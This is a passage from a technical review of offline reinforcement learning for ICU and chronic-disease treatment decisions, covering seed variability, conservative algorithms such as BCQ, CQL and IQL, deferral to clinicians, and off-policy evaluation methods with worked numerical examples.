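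The policies also recommended more treatment than physicians gave for mild illness, and less for severe illness. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the LSTM and GRU policies were five to seven times as likely to recommend vasopressors as physicians were to give them. For the sickest patients, physicians often gave the maximum dose of both drugs, but the networks rarely recommended it. Lu and colleagues suspect that the networks did not properly account for severity and extrapolated to treatments that doctors seldom give to such patients.

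These results date from 2020 and come from one hospital and an algorithm without a conservative penalty. They may also understate how much policies trained with different random seeds disagree, because two such policies can each recommend vasopressors in 30% of steps but for different patients.

### Do newer algorithms agree across seeds?

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a newer study outside medicine, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained two algorithms with ten seeds on 18 simulated movement tasks. Both algorithms earned high rewards, but their policies still differed greatly between seeds. In one task, some versions of a running robot started with a small hop and others with a walk.

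Their remedy is to choose actions with probabilities instead of always taking the highest Q-value:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

The temperature α controls how random the choice is. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Hussing and colleagues proved that if α is at least D/κ, where D is the largest difference between two runs' Q-values in a state and κ is a number, then the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 2κ.

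Suppose one run predicts a value of 60 for dose A and 58 for dose B, and another predicts 57 and 61. If each run recommends the dose with the higher value, the first recommends A and the second recommends B. With α set to 30, the first run chooses A 52% of the time and the second 47%. The two policies nearly agree, but only because both choose almost at random, so they still provide no evidence about which dose is better.

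The method set α from the disagreement between two networks within the same run. It reduced the divergence between seeds about a hundredfold, with little loss of reward when well tuned, but the algorithms in these experiments could collect new data. In a small test with fixed data that covered only some of the actions, raising α from 0.1 to 0.15 made the policy choose more of the actions missing from the data, whose values were overestimated, and learning collapsed. The method could therefore be risky for training on patient records.

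The medical evidence is less direct. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) found that its policies avoided unfamiliar patient states in similar ways across five seeds, but this does not establish that they recommended the same doses. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* used an older method based on similarities between patients and reported 93% agreement over repeated runs for sepsis and 95% for HIV. Those runs differed in their simulated patient trajectories, so the figures are not comparable to agreement between retrained neural networks. Tan and colleagues reported average outcomes for their conservative network, but not agreement between seeds.

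Pei and colleagues describe the error specific to one seed as "invisible at selection time". In their system, a language model proposes doses that clinicians might choose, and networks trained on patient outcomes rank them. To reduce seed error, they use three networks, each with two sets of Q-values, and average each set across the networks. They also favor doses on which the two averaged sets agree. Because the averaging comes first, this check can miss disagreement between the three networks. Their confidence intervals also omit the variation that retraining would cause.

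Networks trained with different seeds still learn from the same patients, so their agreement doesn't show that the recommendation would hold for a different sample. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a stricter test, which keeps the random seed fixed, changes the data, and requires the algorithm to produce an identical policy with high probability. In the two-dose example, two hospitals with independent samples of 200 patients per dose would recommend the same dose only 52% of the time.

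The choice of method can also change the recommendation when there is only one decision and no confounding. *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 methods on data from two randomised trials, one in stroke and one in head injury. The methods disagreed considerably about which patients to treat, although closely related methods agreed more.

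### Why averages hide these errors

Opposite errors in mild and severe cases can cancel out in an average. In this invented example, a policy gives vasopressors too often to patients with mild illness and too rarely to those with severe illness:

| Patients | Decisions | Clinicians give vasopressors | Policy gives vasopressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 800 | 16 (2%) | 96 (12%) |
| Severe illness | 200 | 140 (70%) | 60 (30%) |
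| All | 1,000 | 156 (15.6%) | 156 (15.6%) |

The overall rates are identical, but the policy differs from the clinicians in at least 160 of the 1,000 decisions. Reporting results by severity would reveal the problem in this example, but a rare combination such as severe sepsis with kidney failure may include too few patients for a reliable comparison.

Similarly, average survival can rise even when a policy harms some patients. If a policy raises survival by one percentage point in 95% of patients and lowers it by ten points in the other 5%, average survival still rises by 0.45 points. Zhao therefore recommends testing policies separately in clinically important groups.

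The average is also a poor measure of how a policy handles close decisions. If two doses differ by one percentage point of survival, swapping them for every patient changes average survival by only one point, which few retrospective studies could detect. Policies trained from two different random seeds can therefore have almost the same estimated value but recommend different doses for many patients.

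### What a model could report instead

A model could show the gap in predicted value between its best treatments, along with the uncertainty of that gap. In the two-dose example, a predicted gap of 2 points would have a 95% interval from about −12 to 16, so a doctor could see that the data do not show which dose is better. A small gap may mean that the doses work equally well, or that the records contain too little variation to compare them. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) argues that a useful sepsis dataset needs different treatments in the same state, and outcomes that differ with the treatment. A large gap can also mislead, since overestimation often makes a rare dose look much better than the rest, so the model should also show how many similar patients received each dose.

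It could also report how many retrained networks recommend the same dose. If 11 of 20 networks recommend one dose and 9 recommend another, the recommendation deserves little weight. Agreement among all 20 is more informative, especially if each network was trained on a different random sample of patients, but it does not rule out confounding. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations where policies agree across many design choices, and having clinicians and epidemiologists examine those recommendations separately.

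The model could make no recommendation when the evidence is too weak. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) describes a rule that leaves the decision to the clinician if the uncertainty interval for the treatment's effect includes zero. The interval covers both random error and possible confounding. In the two-dose example, a 95% interval for random error alone would allow a recommendation in about 6% of cases. The share of all cases with a wrong recommendation would fall from 39% to 1.2%, but about one in five of the remaining recommendations would be wrong. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that returns all the treatments that the data cannot separate.

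Sometimes the model could recommend collecting more information instead of a treatment. In the lactate example, the recommended dose changes at a level of 3.0, and the current level could be above that even though the result from ten hours ago was 1.8. A new blood test would be more useful than a dose based on the old result. Zhao likewise argues that uncertainty should determine whether a system recommends a treatment, defers to a clinician or collects more data.

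Deferring to a clinician is harder to build into a sequence of decisions than into one decision. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gives the algorithm a small bonus for abstaining when it is uncertain, but covers only a single choice between two treatments. In deep Q-learning, the target for an earlier dose normally assumes that the policy will choose the next one. If a clinician will choose it instead, the target should use the value of the clinician's likely choice, much as SARSA does. This could change how the model ranks the earlier doses.

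## Which methods make training more stable, and what do they cost?

Offline algorithms guard during training against inflated Q-values for treatments with little evidence, because these values raise the targets for earlier steps. A doctor can ignore the resulting recommendation, but that does not correct the earlier targets. Some algorithms exclude treatments that rarely appear in the records, some lower their Q-values, and others never use the value of an unrecorded treatment.

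An invented state shows how these approaches differ. Suppose 200 patients were in nearly the same condition, and a DQN predicts these Q-values for four of the available treatments:

| Treatment | Patients who received it | Predicted Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low vasopressor dose | 120 | 58 |
| Medium vasopressor dose | 60 | 62 |
| High vasopressor dose | 20 | 66 |
| Very high dose without fluids | 0 | 80 |

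An ordinary DQN recommends the last treatment, although that treatment's true value may be 30. The high dose's value of 66 corresponds to 83% survival, but with only 20 patients, that value has a standard error of about 17 points. We therefore can't tell from the records whether the high dose is better than the medium dose.

### Excluding rare treatments

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in their paper on extrapolation error, lets the policy choose only treatments that clinicians plausibly would have chosen. In the version for a fixed list of treatments, a network G estimates the probability of each clinician choice. A treatment is allowed if

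G(a | s) / maxₐ″ G(a″ | s) > τ

Here the denominator is the probability of the most common treatment, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The target then takes its maximum over allowed treatments only:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), over allowed a′

In the example, the ratios are 1 for the low dose, 0.5 for the medium dose, 0.17 for the high dose and 0 for the treatment that nobody received. With a threshold of 0.05, BCQ recommends the high dose. With 0.3 it recommends the medium dose, and above 0.5 it recommends the low dose, which is the most common choice. The rule also depends on G, a network trained on the same limited records, and its estimates of how common a treatment is can be wrong in unusual states.

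In their ventilator study, Liu and colleagues used BCQ with a threshold of 0.05 to choose among 18 combinations of settings. They trained it on 21,595 stays from eICU, a database of many American intensive care units, and tested it on 5,105 stays from MIMIC-IV. From the MIMIC-IV records, they estimated hospital mortality at 29.1% under the policy and 30.6% under the clinicians. The policy recommended large breaths and low end-expiratory pressure more often than the clinicians did, but standard care for acute respiratory distress syndrome favours small breaths and higher pressure to protect the lungs. Liu and colleagues suggest this standard strategy may not suit every ventilated patient. BCQ checks only how common a treatment is, so it allowed a policy that departs from a well-known safety practice.

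### Penalising high values

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every treatment available but adds a penalty to the loss. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the method. In its most common version, the loss is:

L = α · E[ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ ( y − Q(s, a) )² ]

Here a is the recorded treatment, the sum runs over all treatments a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term log Σ exp Q is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value, so the penalty is large when some treatment has a much higher Q-value than the one the clinicians gave. Training reduces the penalty by lowering that higher Q-value and raising the Q-value of the recorded treatment. The position paper by Luo and colleagues prints the penalty with its sign reversed, which would raise the values of untried treatments.

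For a table of Q-values with fixed targets, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives the value at which each recorded treatment settles:

Q(s, a) = y − α · ( m / p − 1 )

Here p is the share of patients who received the treatment, and m is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all treatments. CQL lowers the value of a treatment whose m is larger than its p, meaning that the network rates it highly but clinicians seldom chose it. If the first three values in the example are the targets, the results are:

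| Treatment | No penalty | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 58 | 58.9 | 59.5 | **60.2** |
| Medium dose | 62 | 61.5 | **60.8** | 59.9 |
| High dose | 66 | **61.7** | 60.5 | 59.1 |

The data provide no target for the value of the treatment that nobody received, so training lowers that value until it no longer matters. All three penalties remove that danger, but each leads to a different recommendation, shown in bold. With α = 10, CQL chooses the low dose mainly because clinicians gave it most often. The same α has a much stronger effect when rewards are ±1 than when they are ±100, so α values are not comparable between studies.

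CQL takes almost no extra computation in a sepsis network, because the network already outputs all 25 Q-values and CQL can simply add them up. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* criticises CQL for needing a lot of computing power, because the algorithm has to sample unseen actions at every training step. That problem matters for robots with continuous movements.

### Using only recorded treatments

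Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never looks up the value of an unrecorded treatment. A separate network V learns a value for each state, and the target becomes:

y = r + γ · V(s′)

If V were the average Q-value of the recorded treatments, IQL would evaluate the clinicians' policy, much as SARSA does. To find something better, it trains V with an uneven loss:

L = E[ w · ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )² ]

The weight w is q when the recorded treatment's Q-value is above V, and 1 − q when it is below. When q is above 0.5, Q-values above V count more than those below it, which raises V. The resulting V is called an expectile. In the example, V is 60.0 for q = 0.5, 62.7 for q = 0.9 and 65.4 for q = 0.99, and the calculation never uses the inflated 80. The policy then learns to imitate clinicians, giving more weight to treatments whose Q-values exceed V.

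As q approaches 1, V approaches the highest recorded value, which in this state comes from 20 patients who may have done well by chance. IQL does not separately check whether a value is based on 20 patients or 2,000. With a low q, IQL stays close to imitation.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

An ensemble tries to detect poorly supported values directly. Several networks predict the same Q-value, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple k of their standard deviation:

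Q_low(s, a) = mean of the predictions − k · (standard deviation of the predictions)

Suppose five networks predict 45, 65, 80, 95 and 115 for the very high dose without fluids. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is about 27, so with k = 1 the value falls to 53 and the dose no longer ranks first. If they predict 77, 79, 80, 81 and 83 instead, the value falls only to about 78 and the dose still ranks first. Because the penalty is small when the networks agree, the robot task described earlier needed as many as 500 networks, which takes a lot of computation.

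Distance to the nearest records is a cheaper signal. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* adds it to IQL. For each recorded pair of state and treatment, the algorithm calculates the mean distance to the ten nearest other pairs. The closest 30% receive no penalty. For the rest, a score U measures how far the distance lies above that limit, in units of its typical spread, and the reward becomes:

r_new = r − λ · (2 − 1.5ρ) · max(0, U), where ρ = 1 / (1 + max(0, U))

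A score of 1 gives a penalty of 1.25λ and a score of 3 gives about 4.9λ, where λ is a constant the researcher chooses. The algorithm calculates these penalties once, before training, so they add almost no computing time. But it calculates them only for recorded pairs, and a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms is far from all others whatever the treatment, so even standard care for that patient can be penalized. The paper proves that a large enough penalty keeps the estimated value below the true one. The proof assumes that the network is already accurate for every recorded pair, which is doubtful when records are few or confounded.

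In a robot simulator, the penalty raised the average score on a hopping task from 80.1 to 98.9 over five random seeds and reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 21.8 to 5.3. It made little difference on two other robots. The sepsis results from MIMIC-III are much weaker evidence. With the penalty, agreement with clinicians fell from 68.7% to 64.2% overall but rose from 75.0% to 86.4% in the last steps of treatment. The network's value estimates were also slightly higher for its own choices than for the clinicians', whereas plain IQL's estimates were slightly lower for its own choices. Because each network's choices were scored with its own estimates, this does not show that patients would do better, and the paper gives no estimate of survival.

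### What caution changed on clinical records

An early comparison shows how strongly a conservative penalty can change a policy. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, trained a double DQN and CQL on 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the policy could keep, raise or lower the current doses, or add a drug from one of ten groups. The reward was +1 if HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood glucose, was at or below 7% at the next visit, with deductions for dangerously low glucose and for complications or death. They estimated each policy's total reward by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled its choices:

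| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated reward | Treatment intensified when HbA1c was above 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | −6.7 | 40.3% |
| Double DQN | 1.5% | −3.1 | 97.5% |
| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 3.7 | 37.8% |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 5.5 | 57.5% |

The double DQN recommended adding new drugs far more often than doctors did and matched their decisions in 1.5% of visits. This pattern is expected when the maximum favours treatments with little data. CQL's recommendations were much closer to the doctors' decisions and had a higher estimated reward. However, all the rewards are estimates from the records, and the clinicians' score had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three random splits of the patients.

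CQL judges treatments one step at a time. A series of common choices can still lead a patient into a condition that the records do not cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* addresses this with a method called OGSRL. It learns a model of how patients respond, trains the policy on courses of illness that the model generates, and uses a classifier, the "guardian", to flag pairs of state and treatment that lie outside the data. The policy maximises its expected reward under two kinds of limit:

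- the expected discounted number of flagged steps must stay below a threshold;
- the expected discounted cost of unsafe conditions must do so too. In the sepsis experiment, these are an oxygen saturation below 92% and a urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, describe two other methods that plan with a learned model and guard against its errors. One subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and the other assigns low values to everything outside the region where the model is reliable.

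OGSRL's experiment used 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III and continuous doses instead of 25 fixed ones. Without the guardian, the policy matched clinicians in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, and the paper could not estimate its mortality. With the guardian, agreement rose to 55% and estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for CQL and 6.3% for the clinicians. Adding the guardian to CQL brought it closer to the clinicians but did not lower its estimated mortality, which was 5.5% with the guardian.

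These figures were estimated from records, not by testing the policies on patients. The 6.3% mortality estimated here for ordinary care is a reason to doubt them, because it is roughly half the mortality of about 13% in the MIMIC-III cohort that Raghu and colleagues used. The safety limits apply to the average over patients, so a policy can meet them while some patients stay below 92% saturation.

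The theoretical guarantee deserves similar caution, especially for small datasets. If the two error levels in the theorem differ by 0.01, the printed formula requires only 13 samples for 95% confidence that the guardian's region lies inside the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, would require about 15,000. The experiments also replaced the theorem's classifier with a simpler approximation.

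None of these safeguards makes up for having too few patients. Shin, Lee and colleagues, in *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested CQL in EpiCare, a simulator of treatment for eight invented diseases. When they cut the training data from 131,072 patient episodes to 1,024, CQL's average score fell from 54.4 to 15.8. They raised it to 40.1 by joining the beginning of one patient's record to the end of another's at a point where the two patients were in similar states. When the states were not similar enough to join directly, a network generated a short transition between them.

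Shin and colleagues confirmed the gain in the simulator, where they could run the policies. The method is riskier with hospital records because it joins the early part of one patient's bad course to the later part of another's good one, creating recoveries that nobody observed. If the first patient was sicker in a way that the chart did not show, that recovery may have been impossible.

### Adding medical knowledge

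Clinical rules can forbid a treatment whatever its Q-value. Nambiar and colleagues used four for diabetes. For example, the policy could not add metformin when kidney filtration was below 30 mL/min/1.73 m², or a sulphonylurea in patients over 70. If A(s) is the set of treatments that the rules permit, the policy becomes:

π(s) = the treatment in A(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

Without enforcement, CQL followed each rule in at least 98.7% of the cases where the rule applied, compared with 88.1% to 94.3% for the double DQN, so enforcing the rules changed CQL very little. Enforcement raised the double DQN's estimated reward from −3.1 to −0.2, although that estimate was very imprecise.

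Nambiar and colleagues applied the rules only when the policy chose a treatment. This keeps a forbidden drug away from the patient but leaves its Q-value in the training targets, where it can still inflate the value of earlier steps. Applying the same rules when taking the maximum in those targets would prevent that. Rules also cover only known dangers. In the sepsis example, a ban on very high vasopressor doses without fluids would remove the inflated value of 80 but would not help choose between the medium and high doses.

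Language models can contribute broader medical knowledge. Pei and colleagues use one to propose plausible doses. *ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model only to convert text into numbers. The text comes from fixed templates that turn the patient's measurements into three short descriptions, covering overall severity, the response to the last treatment and current risks. A separate network then chooses the dose using these numbers and the original measurements. During training, that network also learns from alternatives to the recorded dose if a forecasting model predicts a better short-term response with little uncertainty. Most of these alternatives are within two dose levels of the recorded dose.

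The forecasting model predicts changes in SAPS-II, a severity score for intensive care. Over ten steps on MIMIC-III, the estimated improvement was 8.8 points for ClinSDT, 2.9 for a DQN, 0.3 for BCQ and −1.3 for IQL. But each method had its own forecasting model, so these estimates are not on a common scale, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A method can score well because its forecasting model overestimates improvement. ClinSDT's estimate fell to 1.5 without the text descriptions, but the experiment cannot show whether they improved treatment.

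### A policy that seldom departs from practice

The diuretic study by Lee and colleagues combines several of these precautions in a procedure called PROP-RL. Unlike the algorithms above, PROP-RL also addresses how to choose a policy without overfitting the choice to one favorable split of the data.

Lee and colleagues described each patient-day with 243 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and past treatments. A neural network compressed these features, and a clustering method grouped similar patient-days into states. They randomly divided the 29,765 hospitalisations from 2015 to 2018 into training and validation sets in ten different ways, and for each division they built versions with 20 to 160 states. They checked that patients moved between states and that the states reflected differences in mortality and SOFA score. Each decision used information from the previous day's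 window, so that the state before a treatment did not include the treatment's effect.

The learning algorithm combined BCQ's exclusion of unlikely treatments with a penalty for uncertain parts of the data. Lee and colleagues averaged the validation results over the ten divisions for each combination of settings. They then retrained the model with the best combination on all the data from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 hospitalisations from 2019.

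Before this test, the researchers added the rule that leaves a decision to the clinician if neither choice would change the predicted outcome by more than a set threshold. The final policy differed from usual practice in only two of its 60 states, where it always recommended the diuretic. Clinicians had given it on 34% and 35% of the days in those states. The patients averaged about 70 years old and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may explain the clinicians' reluctance. They also had raised levels of BNP, a hormone that increases when excess fluid strains the heart, although in one state the average was barely above that of the whole cohort.

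Among the 2,152 test hospitalisations that included either state, estimated mortality was 3.8% under the clinicians' policy and 2.2% under the learned one, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.8). Across all 6,805 test hospitalisations, the estimates were 6.2% and 5.7%, and the confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

The result for the two states is promising, but it rests on few deaths, about 12 (2.2% of an effective sample size of 550). In these states, doctors may also have withheld the diuretic from patients who looked dehydrated or frail, which would confound the result if such patients were more likely to die for other reasons. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding may remain and call for prospective testing.

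Lee and colleagues tested the procedure with parts removed. Without the deferral rule, the policy had to make a recommendation in every state. No version then reached the minimum effective sample size of 10% of the validation set, so none could be evaluated reliably. With the deferral rule but only one division of the data and one set of states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians' 6.2%. With ten divisions but one set of states, the worst case was 6.0%, and the full procedure reached 5.7%.

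The trade-off for this stability is a narrow policy. It makes one yes-or-no decision a day, doesn't choose a dose, and departs from majority practice on about 5% of patient-days. A sepsis policy that chooses among 25 treatments every four hours would spread the same number of patients across many more choices.

### Recommending a set of treatments

Leaving a decision to the clinician is one way to handle treatments with similar values. A policy can also return every treatment whose Q-value is close to the best:

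S(s) = { a : Q(s, a) ≥ maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − ε }

In the CQL example with α = 1, the medium dose scores 61.5 and the high dose 61.7. With a margin ε of 1 point, the policy returns both and leaves out the low dose, which scores 58.9. The 0.2-point difference no longer decides between the two doses, and the doctor can choose using information missing from the record, such as how the patient looks.

A small margin can still add up over a long illness. Suppose ε is 2 points, or one percentage point of survival, and the doctor happens to choose the worst treatment in the set at each of 18 steps. Even if every Q-value is correct, the total loss can reach

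2 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁷) ≈ 33 points

That is more than 16 percentage points of survival. The Q-values are accurate only if every later choice is the best one, but the policy allows any choice in the set. A safer version trains with the lowest value in the next state's set instead of the highest. The margin then covers later choices too, but the sets become smaller.

A fixed margin also does not account for how precise the values are. With a standard error of 17 points for the high dose, the data cannot rule out the low dose either. The method by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, which returns all treatments that the data cannot separate, would give larger sets in such a state. When data are very scarce, the set may contain nearly every treatment, which reflects the uncertainty accurately but does not help a doctor choose.

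### Does caution preserve clinicians' mistakes?

A method that stays close to clinicians' decisions may also preserve their bad habits. In the Singapore diabetes records, doctors left treatment unchanged in 51% of visits with HbA1c above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect short consultations or limited expertise rather than a considered decision. With α = 1, CQL's penalty reproduced this pattern, which a better policy might correct. CQL intensified treatment in 37.8% of such visits, slightly less often than the doctors did.

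They tried to reduce this effect by changing how often each treatment appears in the training data. Their most aggressive version gave all 13 options equally many examples. CQL then intensified treatment in 76.1% of the visits above target, and its estimated reward rose from 3.7 to 5.7. But the rarest option accounted for only about 130 of the 1.3 million visits, and the procedure made some options more than 700 times as frequent. Repeating the same few patients weakens the penalty without adding evidence about the drug. More treatment is also not always better. The double DQN intensified treatment in 97.5% of these visits and had a much lower estimated reward.

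Supporters of cautious methods can reply that clinicians do not all act alike. If a third of them give a diuretic and two thirds do not, the records contain both choices, and a cautious algorithm can still prefer the minority's, as happened in Lee and colleagues' two states. The algorithm can also combine good decisions from different patients. OGSRL goes further by limiting the policy to familiar states and treatments without penalising every departure from the most common choice.

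This reply is convincing where practice varies for reasons unrelated to the patient's prognosis. If every doctor gives too little of a drug, the records contain no higher doses for comparison, so an algorithm that recommends one does so without evidence. Removing the penalty would not provide that evidence.

These cautious methods also don't correct for confounding. In the earlier example of 200 patients with hidden differences in severity, half the patients received each dose, so BCQ allows both. CQL lowers the misleading value of the low dose by only α points, from 64 to 63 if α is 1, while the value of the high dose is about 35. IQL uses the same two recorded values. All three methods would recommend the low dose, which is worse for both groups of patients.

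### Why the penalty is hard to set

In the four-treatment example, penalties of 1, 2 and 10 led to the high, medium and low dose, respectively. Researchers cannot use the training loss to choose the penalty, α, because α is part of that loss. They usually train several policies and keep the one with the best retrospective estimate.

The sepsis results of Nambiar and colleagues show how little such estimates may reveal. They trained CQL on MIMIC-III with rewards of ±1 and five values of α. Each score is the mean over three random splits of the patients, followed by its standard deviation:

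| α | Estimated reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.203 ± 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 ± 0.051 |
| 0.8 | 0.147 ± 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.135 ± 0.087 |
| 1.0 | 0.175 ± 0.018 |

The weakest penalty has the highest score, but the scores do not rise or fall steadily with α. The highest score is 0.043 above the average of the five, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.04 if all five policies were equally good and their errors were independent. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate is another case of taking the maximum over noisy values, and it overestimates that policy's value in the same way.

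A weak penalty also makes a policy's estimated score noisier, because the policy differs more from the clinicians and fewer past patients received the treatments it recommends. The score is then more likely to be very high by luck. Requiring a large effective sample size reduces this risk but favours policies that stay close to the clinicians, even if others are better. Lee and colleagues combined such a requirement with averages over ten splits of the data. This makes the choice less dependent on one lucky split, but a confounder that affects all the records biases all ten results.

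In a simulator, researchers can run the policies trained with α = 1, 2 and 10 and keep the one with the best results. A hospital could make the same comparison only by dosing patients according to each policy. This difficulty also applies to BCQ's threshold, IQL's q, the distance penalty's λ and the share of weights to remove from a sparse network.

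## Can historical records show that a learned policy is better than clinicians?

A hospital with several trained policies needs to know whether any would do better than its clinicians, but its records contain only outcomes under the clinicians' treatment. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how an untried policy would have performed. Most of the estimated mortalities and rewards in the previous sections come from this method.

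Researchers mainly use weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation to evaluate learned policies from historical records. All three assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, so none of them corrects for unrecorded confounders.

### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) uses the real outcomes of past patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's choices. Each patient i receives a weight:

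ρᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the treatment that the patient received at step t, π is the probability that the policy would choose it, and b is the probability that clinicians would. The product runs over all of the patient's steps. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' total discounted rewards, G:

V = Σ ρᵢ Gᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment in each state, and clinicians choose that treatment 60% of the time at every step. A single different choice makes π zero, and with it the patient's weight. The chance that clinicians match the policy for all ten steps of a patient's treatment is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so only about 6 of 1,000 patients count toward the estimate. Each has a weight of 1/0.6¹⁰, or about 165. If 15% of patients treated this way die, there is a 38% chance that all six survive and the policy appears to prevent every death. With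 one death among the six, estimated survival would be 83%.

Ordinary importance sampling divides by the total number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. If seven of 1,000 patients matched, each with a weight of 165, and all survived with a reward of 100, the estimate would be 7 × 165 × 100 / 1,000, or about 116, although certain survival is worth only 100. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) always gives an estimate within the range of observed rewards, but it is biased in small samples.

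The number of patients that effectively contribute is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ ρᵢ)² / Σ ρᵢ²

If six patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 6. If one has a weight of 1,000 and the other five have weights of 100, it is only 2.1, because the first patient dominates the average. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted the patients with non-zero weights, which gives an upper limit on the effective sample size. They randomly split 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III into training and test sets 50 times. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment gave only 167 patients a non-zero weight.

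WIS also requires that clinicians sometimes choose each treatment the policy recommends, and that researchers know how often. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities, and small errors multiply across steps. If the estimate is 50% per step when the true figure is 60%, the weight of a patient with ten steps is about six times too large. Luo and colleagues found that their model of the clinicians' policy made its largest errors on treatments to which it gave low probabilities, and these treatments produce the largest weights. When they tried to correct the probabilities with a standard calibration method, more of them moved towards 0 and 1 and the largest weights became even larger.

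### Why giving no treatment can look best

In one comparison by Gottesman and colleagues, a form of weighted importance sampling (WIS) rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the learned policy and the clinicians. Only patients who had received neither treatment kept a non-zero weight, and they were at lower risk than the rest. In theory, a severely ill patient who received neither would get a large weight and represent many others. If the test set contains no such patient, the estimate excludes the severely ill.

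Patients with long illnesses are also more likely to be excluded, because their treatment has to match the policy at more steps. With a 60% chance of matching at each step, a three-step patient has a 22% chance of matching throughout, compared with 0.6% for a ten-step patient. The patients whose treatment matched the policy learned by Gottesman and colleagues stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, while the average for all patients was 13.

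Some sepsis studies avoid weights and plot mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. The result is often a U-shaped curve with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree. This is weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for a random policy and for one that never treats. This happens because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. Most dose levels are also close to zero compared with the highest one, so the difference from the recommended dose is usually about the same as the dose given.

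### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a new network to predict the Q-values of one fixed policy. The training target is:

y = r + γ · Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

This target uses the value of what the policy would choose in the next state, whereas a DQN's uses the highest Q-value there. If the policy always picks one treatment, the sum reduces to that treatment's Q-value. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) uses this form. After training, researchers average the predicted values over the patients' first states.

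Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses data from every patient and doesn't need the probability that clinicians would choose each treatment. Frost and Harris chose it for their insulin data because the clinicians' policy was unknown and complex. They estimated the value of the clinicians' own decisions with SARSA, so that both estimates in the comparison came from trained networks.

FQE assumes that the network can represent the policy's true Q-values and that the records contain enough of the treatments the policy chooses. If the records contain too few, FQE has the same extrapolation error as the DQN it is supposed to check. If the policy recommends a rare dose because a few patients survived on it by chance, FQE fitted to the same patients will also overvalue that dose. Training and evaluation therefore need different patients. FQE also greatly overestimated the value of policies trained on two-hour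 and four-hour steps in the insulin simulator described earlier.

Still, FQE is a better check than the Q-values of the network that produced the policy. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a study of stroke treatment, Rhee (2026) found that networks' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE estimates across about 450 training runs. Rhee also cites Tang and Wiens (2021), in which FQE's ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.89 with their true order, compared with less than 0.3 for rankings by the networks' own Q-values.

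### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction and corrects it with real outcomes. It works backwards from the last step of each patient's record:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ) ] · ( rₜ + γ · Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) )

Here V̂ and Q̂ are a model's predicted values, often from FQE. The bracket on the right is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

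In an example with one decision and 100 similar patients, the policy recommends dose A, and the model predicts a value of 60 for it. Clinicians gave dose A to 50 of the patients, whose average reward was 50. The ratio of probabilities is 1/0.5, or 2, for these patients and zero for the others. The average correction is therefore 0.5 × 2 × (50 − 60), or −10, which lowers the estimate from 60 to 50.

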